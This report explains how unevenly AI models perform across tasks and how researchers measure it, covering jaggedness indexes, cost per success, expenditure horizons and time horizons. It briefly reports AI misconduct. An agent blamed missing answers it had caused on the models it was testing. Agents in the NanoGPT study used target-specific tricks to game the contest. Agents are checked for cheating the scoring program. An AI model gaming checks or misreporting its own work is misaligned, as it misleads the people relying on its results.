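# Uneven AI efficiency across tasks and what it means for deployment risk

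## What uneven AI ability is and how it is measured

The same AI model can outperform specialists at one task and fail at another that most people find easy, and its mix of strengths and failures resembles no particular person's. Researchers call this unevenness, relative to human ability at each task, jaggedness. It matters for safety because a model's ability can also vary across harmful tasks. A model might make one kind of fraud almost effortless and be of little use for some other crime, and its overall score would not show which. Deployment risk, meaning the chance and size of harm once the public or the model's developer is using it, therefore depends on where a model's strengths lie as well as on its general ability.

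In this field, a model usually means a large neural network trained on huge amounts of text and other data. It produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An agent is a model given tools, such as a web browser or code editor, so that it can carry out tasks in many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of people on those tasks.

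### Mathematics and office work in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on both very hard mathematics and its own office work, and the results differ widely. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4, the top level of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. The newsletter Latent Space gave the score as 97.6%.

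Two months later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. None of the models did the work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

An earlier round, in October, tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the output against the requirements it would apply to a human colleague, so 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, but they warn against reading this as two-thirds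 of the way to automation. The models may have earned the easier points, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

Some of the failures are odd for systems that can do research mathematics. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the cap on how much text a model may read and write while attempting a task) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style, but it crammed so much into a chart that the chart communicated little.

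This is a small test of one organisation's work, and the organisation did its own marking. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make models look bad. But a much broader test supports the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an older model, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. That share is low but rising fast, since the best agent at the benchmark's release managed 2.5%.

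The kinds of failure are changing as well. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found few simple errors or invented facts in the newest model, and its remaining weaknesses were in taste and judgment. He asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, the second was a children's game, and the model produced something good only after further feedback. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He says he can't always tell whether a problem comes from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a vague instruction, which makes the remaining jaggedness hard to measure.

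### What "capability" can mean

The word "capability" does not distinguish between whether a model can do a task at all, how reliably it does so, and at what cost. A small programming test by Kryukov and Petrov (2026) measured all three separately. They gave models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and ran each model 63 times, or three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, so two of its five failures were on tasks it solved in another attempt. Its 63 runs cost $75 in total. Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in 58 runs, so the two models would tie in a ranking by accuracy, but its runs cost $120 and its median run took 9.7 minutes, compared with 5.4 for Fable 5.1.

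Which number matters depends on the user. Someone who can recognise a good answer and throw away the bad ones may be content with a model that succeeds one time in five, provided that attempts are cheap. Someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time. Benchmarks mostly report a single success rate, and a reader who knows only that rate can't tell how much money or time went into it. OpenAI does give both for computer use: GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. (This is the same model that scores 98% on research mathematics.)

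### History of the idea

The observation that AI ability is uneven is older than language models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while basic perception took a great deal, which became known as Moravec's paradox. GPT-3 showed the same pattern in 2020. It handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

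The use of "jagged" to describe uneven AI ability dates from 2023, when Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), access to AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The consultants could not tell which tasks the AI could do, and how hard a task felt to them was a poor guide. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence".

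### Why models are uneven

The leading explanation is that reinforcement learning works very well when a computer can score a model's attempts at a problem. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring ones more likely. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known one, or test a piece of code, millions of times at little expense. No such program exists for a business strategy whose results take years to appear. In the 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives this as the first reason to expect AI to stay uneven. Epoch's results fit this explanation, since the models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment.

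Ease of checking can't fully explain uneven ability, since strengths differ even among subjects where checking is easy. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Developers presumably focus on different subjects.

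Toner adds three causes. First, a model can only use information that someone can give it. A code base is text and can be given to the model in full, whereas a colleague of hers who manages university grants relies on several clumsy web portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to call for an exception. Second, some settings include people trying to make the AI fail, which is a constant problem for an army but rarely one for a scientist working alone. Third, AI's ability at physical work lags behind its ability at work on a screen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks.

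Gans offers a mathematical argument that growth in models won't by itself remove this unevenness. He pictures a model's knowledge as pylons under a bridge, with guesswork in the spans between them. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore meet a model's gaps more often than an average over gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes every crossing safer. The walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans, so the relative unevenness is unchanged.

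The argument assumes that new knowledge lands at random, but developers look for gaps and train on them. Margondai and colleagues report that people solved 62% of their attempts at ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while leading models scored under 5% at its release in 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. A weakness measured by an automatically scored benchmark can evidently disappear in little more than a year. Weaknesses that nobody knows how to score are less likely to disappear, which may be why the ones Mollick still finds are matters of taste.

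### Google DeepMind's profile and index

Most discussion of jaggedness has relied on examples. Morris and colleagues propose a method for measuring it, but leave measurements of particular models to later work.

The method starts with a list of abilities, which can be cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the tasks people use AI for. For each one, the evaluator needs a human baseline from either ordinary adults or experts. The baseline describes a group because individuals have uneven abilities too. A model whose strengths and weaknesses match the group's counts as smooth.

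The next step converts each of the model's scores into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Morris and colleagues then clip the result at a limit C. If C is 3, for instance, scores above 3 become 3 and scores below −3 become −3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman score would outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite value. The set of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile. Their worked example uses two tasks: the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles.

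| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

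If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks in about the top 3% of human experts in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning.

The jaggedness index J reduces the profile to one number, the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the average of those scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 0.49, and each of its two scores lies about 1.5 from that average, so J is about 1.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average rises to 1.38 and J falls to about 0.9. The newer model is better on both tasks, and it is smoother because it gained more on the task where the older model was weaker. J is zero when a model is equally far above or below people on every task, even if it is bad at all of them.

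With two tasks, J is half the distance between the scores, and it depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model. The human average in mathematics comes from people who sat the AIME, a group the paper treats as experts. Most ordinary adults would score near zero on that exam. Measured against them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would reach the ceiling of 3 in mathematics, and its J would be about 2. The benchmarks also limit the scores. Even a model with full marks on both tests would get 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, for a J of about 0.47.

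Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit C is somewhat arbitrary and that they compare a model without tools to people without tools, although both usually work with tools. They suggest tying C to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, which corresponds to a z-score of 3.1. This makes the limit easier to interpret but doesn't change it.

Another approach reports a model's profile of capabilities without reducing it to an index. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) rate how heavily each benchmark question draws on 18 cognitive capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then infer from a model's successes and failures the level at which each capability fails. By their analogy, knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres predicts the next jump far better than knowing that the jumper has cleared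 85% of all attempts. In the six AI systems they profiled, the differences between capabilities were larger than the differences between model families. They also asked 410 employees which capabilities their work requires, so that an organisation can match a system to a job.

### What the index leaves out about risk

J is a less reliable guide to danger than it is for ordinary users. Suppose a model equals the average person on nine of ten tasks. J is 0.9 whether the model scores 3 or −3 on the tenth, although the first score is an extreme strength, possibly in breaking into computers, and the second is a severe weakness. Morris and colleagues accept that a single number loses this kind of detail, and the full profile does show the difference. They also suggest that weaknesses can make a system less dangerous when it acts on its own.

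The profile doesn't solve the problem of clipping, though. If one model scores 3 standard deviations above the human average at finding software flaws and another scores 30, both get a 3 after clipping. The limit is meant to keep such outliers from distorting the overall picture, which is reasonable for telling customers what a product is good at, but the outliers matter most when assessing misuse.

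The z-score compares the quality of a model's results with the quality of people's results, and neither the profile nor J includes the money or working time that either side spent. If the price of running a model fell a thousandfold and its answers stayed the same, its profile and J would not change, even though a fraudster who had found the old price too high could now afford to use it.

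## Comparing what a task costs an AI and a person

A score curve plots performance on a task against the amount spent on it. The score can be the speed of a program, the share of a benchmark solved or the chance of completing a single task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, writes the agent's curve as s_A(x) and the person's as s_H(x), where x is the amount spent. Spending can be measured in tokens, hours or dollars, but both curves need the same unit, and dollars are usually the natural choice. The total should include every cost of the work, including experiments and the agent's tokens or the person's wages.

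An ordinary benchmark result is one point on the agent's curve, which is enough if the curve has already flattened. If the curve is still rising, the result depends on where the evaluator stopped. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger token budgets raise scores on several benchmarks. The paper adds that both ends of the curve matter for misuse. The low-budget end shows what people with few resources could do, and the high-budget end shows what a well-funded group could do.

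An evaluator who has both curves can fix a score and compare what the AI and the person each spend to reach it, which gives the human-relative cost. The evaluator can also look for the budget at which the two scores are equal, which gives the expenditure horizon.

### Cost per success

When an AI either completes a task or fails, the price of an attempt is lower than the price of a result. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. To see why, let c be the cost of an attempt, p its chance of success and N the average number of attempts needed. The user always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the user is back at the start. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, and a success costs c/p on average. A user who also pays k to check each attempt pays:

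cost per success = (c + k) / p

If a person charges H for the same task and reliably succeeds, the human-relative cost is H divided by the AI's cost per success. Three invented tasks show how widely it can vary when checking is free:

| Task | Person's cost | AI's cost per attempt | AI's chance of success | AI's cost per success | Human-relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $0.02 | 50% | $0.04 | 250 |
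| B | $4,000 | $400 | 20% | $2,000 | 2 |
| C | any | any | 0% | infinite | 0 |

The AI's success rates on tasks A and B differ by a factor of 2.5, but its cost advantage differs by a factor of 125. On task C, the AI doesn't succeed however much is spent. The zero in that row doesn't show how close the AI came, because a model that gets nine of ten steps right has the same cost per success as one that gets none right.

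Averages can also mislead a buyer with a fixed budget. On task B, $2,000 buys five attempts, and there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five fail.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. A model that misinterprets a problem may do so in the same way every time. In Kryukov and Petrov's programming test, three of Fable 5.1's five failures were on the one task it never solved.

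This is a particular problem when someone computes cost per success from a whole benchmark. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks for agents, reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 tasks for $136.15 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $353.89. That works out at $3.58 per success for Sonnet and $8.23 for Opus. But a hospital that needs one of the unsolved tasks can't necessarily get it for either price, because the average mixes tasks the model finds easy with tasks it may never do. The five extra successes from Opus cost about $44 each, so whether Opus is the better buy depends on what those five are worth. (The costs leave out infrastructure, discarded attempts and the AI judges that mark some of the work.)

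Despite these problems, cost per success can reveal differences between agents with similar scores. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests agents on writing training tasks for other models, and it includes the money spent on rejected tasks in the cost of each usable one. That cost ranged from $4.81 to $27.69 across agents. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same score (0.184 and 0.177), but a usable task from one cost 2.3 times as much as a usable task from the other.

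### The cost of checking

Now suppose a person has to check each attempt at task A, at $2 per check. The AI's cost per success rises from $0.04 to ($0.02 + $2) / 0.5 = $4.04. The human-relative cost falls from 250 to about 2.5, so nearly all of the AI's advantage on this task depended on free checking.

Making the model cheaper would not restore the advantage. Even if the AI were free, two checks would still cost $4 per success, and the ratio would be 2.5. Raising the success rate to 100% would help more, bringing the ratio to about 5. Automating the check would help most. If a program could do it for one cent, the cost per success would be $0.06 and the ratio about 167.

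On task B the same $2 makes almost no difference, because each attempt already costs $400. The AI loses its advantage only when a check costs more than $400, a tenth of the person's price. In general, the AI is cheaper as long as the checking cost k is less than pH − c. For task A that limit is $4.98, about half of the person's price. So even a small checking cost can greatly reduce a large ratio, though only a fairly expensive check removes the advantage altogether.

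Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, found the same effect in real office work. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of them, a professional needed 404 minutes and $361 on average, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and $86. They compared three ways of using a model. The naive ratio divides the human cost by the cost of running the model and assumes that someone uses the output as it is. In the "try once" method, an expert reviews one attempt and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. If M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of review and w the model's success rate, this costs:

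M + R + (1 − w)H

The last method is to keep trying until an attempt passes review, which costs (M + R)/w, as in the formula for cost per success.

| Model | Share of attempts rated better than the professional's | Naive cost ratio | Try once, then do it yourself | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
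| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o had by far the highest naive ratio but was the only model that cost more than the expert working unaided. These are old models, and a newer one would presumably pass review more often. But as long as each review costs $86, even a model that always passes would cost at least about a quarter as much as the professional.

The calculation disfavors the models in some ways. It counts an attempt as a success only if a grader rated it better than the professional's work, yet the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing attempts was "acceptable but subpar". Someone content with acceptable work would therefore see a higher success rate and a lower cost. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's work. But it favors the models by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that go unnoticed, and graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's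 failures as catastrophic.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams that mix programmers and agents. In its results, too, the price of the model matters less than the cost of catching its errors. Better agents were worth their higher price per token because they introduced fewer bugs and needed less supervision. In the cheapest arrangement with capable agents, human developers spent 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs, and 61% of the agent budget went to agents that review code, test it or look for security flaws. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

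### Small budgets and large ones

The human-relative cost of a task depends on the score the evaluator picks, because agents and people progress differently. Agents tend to improve quickly at first and then stall, while people start slowly and keep improving.

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, is a well-known comparison of AI systems and human experts on AI research tasks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but that the experts scored twice as high as the AI when given 32 hours. The time limits don't show what either side cost, and the AI systems tested are now two years old.

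Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a simple model of why the curves might cross. Picture a tree whose apples are the possible improvements to some piece of software. An agent picks quickly and cheaply, but it can only reach the lowest part of the tree, a share λ of the apples. A person picks slowly and can reach all of them. Let r_A and r_H be the rates at which the agent and the person find unpicked apples per dollar. After spending x:

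share picked by the agent alone = λ(1 − e^(−r_A·x))

share picked by the person alone = 1 − e^(−r_H·x)

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples, and r_A is 2 and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000 spent. The agent then finds the apples within its reach 20 times as fast per dollar as the person does.

| Budget | Agent alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 25% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 35% | 10% |
| $5,100 | 40% | 40% |
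| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $5,100, the budget at which the person and the agent do equally well. The human-relative cost depends on the share of apples picked. Picking 20% costs the person $2,230 and the agent $350, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio falls to 4.1 at 35%, and the agent can't pick 45% at any price.

The model also explains why running an agent twice does not double its contribution. A second $5,100 spent on the agent adds almost nothing because the low apples are gone, while a second $5,100 spent on the person raises the total from 40% to 64%. The sensible plan is to spend on the agent until another dollar would achieve more with the person. In this example that point comes at about $1,270, well before the horizon. The agent has then picked 37% of the apples, which would have cost about $4,600 with the person, so using the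 agent saves about $3,300. METR treats this saving as a separate measure, and it is closer than the horizon to what the agent is worth to a buyer.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), a short note on the same subject, makes the stronger claim that, broadly, agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, with few tasks in between. Task B would become one of those few if the AI's success rate fell to 5%, since a success would then cost $8,000, twice the person's price. The note offers little data for the claim but draws a useful consequence from it, that spending on agents is a poor guide to what they achieve. A firm that chooses its spending E to maximise value V minus cost will stop when the last dollar brings in one dollar of value. At that point E/V equals the elasticity of value with respect to spending, the percentage by which value rises when spending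 rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.1, every dollar spent on agents returns ten dollars of value on average. When the curve of value against spending is flat, spending is therefore low relative to value, and an observer who looked only at the bills would underestimate the agents.

### When the expenditure horizon fails

Formally, the expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats the person:

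expenditure horizon = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

"Sup" means the upper limit of the set in brackets. If the agent outperforms the person at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon is infinite. The human-relative cost still works, because it compares what each side spends to get the same result. If the two curves are nearly parallel where they cross, a small error in either one moves the horizon a long way.

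The horizon also works poorly for tasks with only two outcomes. On task A, a person can't complete the task for less than $10, so the agent matches or beats the person at every budget up to $10, and the horizon is $10. By the same reasoning, the horizon for task B is $4,000. On task C, the agent always scores zero, but so does the person until the budget covers the fee. The formula therefore gives a horizon equal to the fee, even though the agent can't do the task. The measure needs a score that rises gradually with effort, such as the speed of a program.

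Evaluators also often estimate the whole curve from a single long run. The early part of that run can understate what an agent could achieve on a small budget, because an agent with $10,000 to spend may begin differently from one with $500.

### METR's NanoGPT study

METR published the first estimates of expenditure horizons in July 2026. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. The contest suits the measure because its score is a number and contributors had already improved it many times. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

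To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model, Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record. Its estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost of each 1% seems to have been stable since early 2025, even though the remaining ideas were presumably harder to find.

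This is a rough figure. The 95% confidence interval for the scaling factor is 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone would put the price of a 1% speedup anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. The estimate also leaves out published research by others that contributors adapted, and the roughly 500 hours that one contributor estimated he spent over a year on background thinking and conversation.

METR then had six models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 graphics processors for experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

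GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly as much as one or two human contributions. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest would have cost about $250,000, so the agents contributed little by comparison.

The horizons change a great deal with the assumed price of human work:

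| Assumed human price of a 1% speedup | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Cutting the human price by a factor of 2.5 reduces the horizon for Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 27 and puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. The $14,400 figure is above the spending limit for any run, so it must be extrapolated from the curve. The measured speedups are more reliable than the dollar values because they don't depend on the human price.

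The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected ideas included tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network when it was about to reach the required standard. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and called one of GPT-5.5's changes to data loading the "coolest one".

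Several features of the design probably make the horizons too short. The agents had continuous access to a lot of hardware and used it wastefully, so experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would cut costs but would not produce much larger speedups. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting record, which left fewer easy improvements. The human cost covers only labour, but adding hardware would change little, since each of the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. Developers haven't said whether they trained their models on this contest, and if they did, the horizons may be too long. The study covers only one problem and tests agents working alone, whereas many researchers use AI as an assistant.

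The largest caveat is that METR tested older models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were all out by then. The AI company Prime Intellect ran these and 15 other models on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Without internet access, the agents tried to cut the number of steps from a baseline of 3,290 towards the human record of 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the best run by Fable 5 closed 81.7% of that gap, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5.

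Those runs differed in length, and the company extended the promising ones, so the final figures overstate the leaders' advantage. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was still well ahead, having closed about 41% of the gap, compared with about 16% for Opus 4.8 and about 8% for GPT-5.5. It then doubled its progress over the following week. This looks less like running out of easy improvements than the curves METR measured do. However, the agents started far behind the human record, where easy improvements were still plentiful, and none of them invented a fundamentally new method.

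Agents have also beaten the best human result when given a large budget. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps on the same contest in May, when the human baseline was 2,990. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on H200 processors over two weeks. At an assumed $3 an hour, the processor time cost $42,000, not including the cost of the models. The agents may well have spent more than people would have to get the same result. Neither experiment measured dollar costs for both agents and people, so the expenditure horizons of the newest models are unknown.

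### Are frontier agents getting more expensive?

If agents could do longer tasks only at a rising cost per hour of human work replaced, their newest abilities would at first be too expensive for most users. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that hourly costs may be rising in this way. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, here 50%. To calculate a model's hourly cost, he divides the cost of using it for a task of that length by the hours a person would need. If a model needs $20 for a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

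Ord read the costs off a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending per task. A person costs about $120 an hour in that chart. Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest, and that lowest cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Costs were much higher near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He noted that the sample was small and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older, expensive model.

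Critics who reanalysed METR's data on individual runs reached the opposite conclusion. They found that models spent roughly 3% of the human cost on the tasks they completed near their 50% time horizon, and that this share did not trend upward from one frontier model to the next. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

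The difference comes from how a spending limit affects the horizon. METR's 50% horizon is a fitted value that depends on successes at many task lengths. When the limit rises above $10, GPT-5 improves mainly on tasks that take people four to 16 hours, and those successes raise the fitted horizon. Ord's calculation then divides the budget needed for a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours. The critics estimate that this kind of calculation overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, the trend in hourly cost is unreliable as well as the level.

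They also measured how fast the time horizon grows if a success counts only when it costs less than a set fraction of the human price. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no limit or a limit anywhere from 1/4 down to 1/32. This is the strongest evidence against Ord's conclusion, because if progress depended on heavy spending, a tight limit should have slowed it.

A separate reply accepts that the total cost of running agents is rising but attributes much of the rise to larger tasks. If one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32, the bill is eight times as high but the hourly cost is the same. Agents would become less competitive only if their cost rose relative to the human cost. The argument clarifies what to measure, but its graphs use invented data. The reply also acknowledges that some advances in 2025, probably including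 those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, did come from spending much more relative to human cost.

Ord's figures still show how expensive the last gains are before a model's curve goes flat. The reanalysis is more convincing on the ordinary cost of work that a model can do, but its 3% figure covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed runs did not produce an upward trend, but it raised the cost of some models, such as o3.

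The 3% also excludes the cost of checking the AI's work. A one-hour task might cost $120 when a person does it and $3.60 per attempt when the AI does it. If half of the AI's attempts succeed and failures cost as much as successes, each success costs $7.20, and the human-relative cost is about 17. If an engineer on the same wage then spends six minutes checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $31.20 and the ratio falls to just under 4.

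## Human time as a measure of task difficulty

The time horizon, the measure at the centre of the dispute over Ord's figures, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An hour of work is a familiar unit, and one scale can cover tasks that take a few seconds and tasks that take several days. But human time only measures difficulty for an AI if the AI is more likely to fail at tasks that take people longer.

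### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can and times them. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Most of the tasks come from the same three fields, and a program can score the results.

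Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

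METR then runs each agent six times on every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check whether the agent cheated the scoring program and whether it had enough tokens. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.3 for a slope of 0.25 and 1.8 for a slope of 0.6, roughly the average in METR's original set of tasks.

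Two agents with the same two-hour horizon can therefore behave quite differently:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, slope 0.6 | Chance of success, slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 68% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 56% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 44% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 32% |

The same curve also gives the 80% horizon. Setting p to 80% makes the left-hand side ln 4, or 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/β doublings shorter than h. With a slope β of 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, and the 80% horizon is 24 minutes. With a slope of 0.25, it is 5.5 doublings, and the 80% horizon is under three minutes.

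The 80% horizon isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that an agent can improve on long tasks and see its 80% horizon fall. The extra successes flatten the curve, which lowers its predictions for short tasks even if the agent does those as well as before.

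### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because many people or agents could divide up the problems.

The people whose times are used for comparison are also newcomers to the work. A job that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours might take much less time for someone who already knows the code base. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

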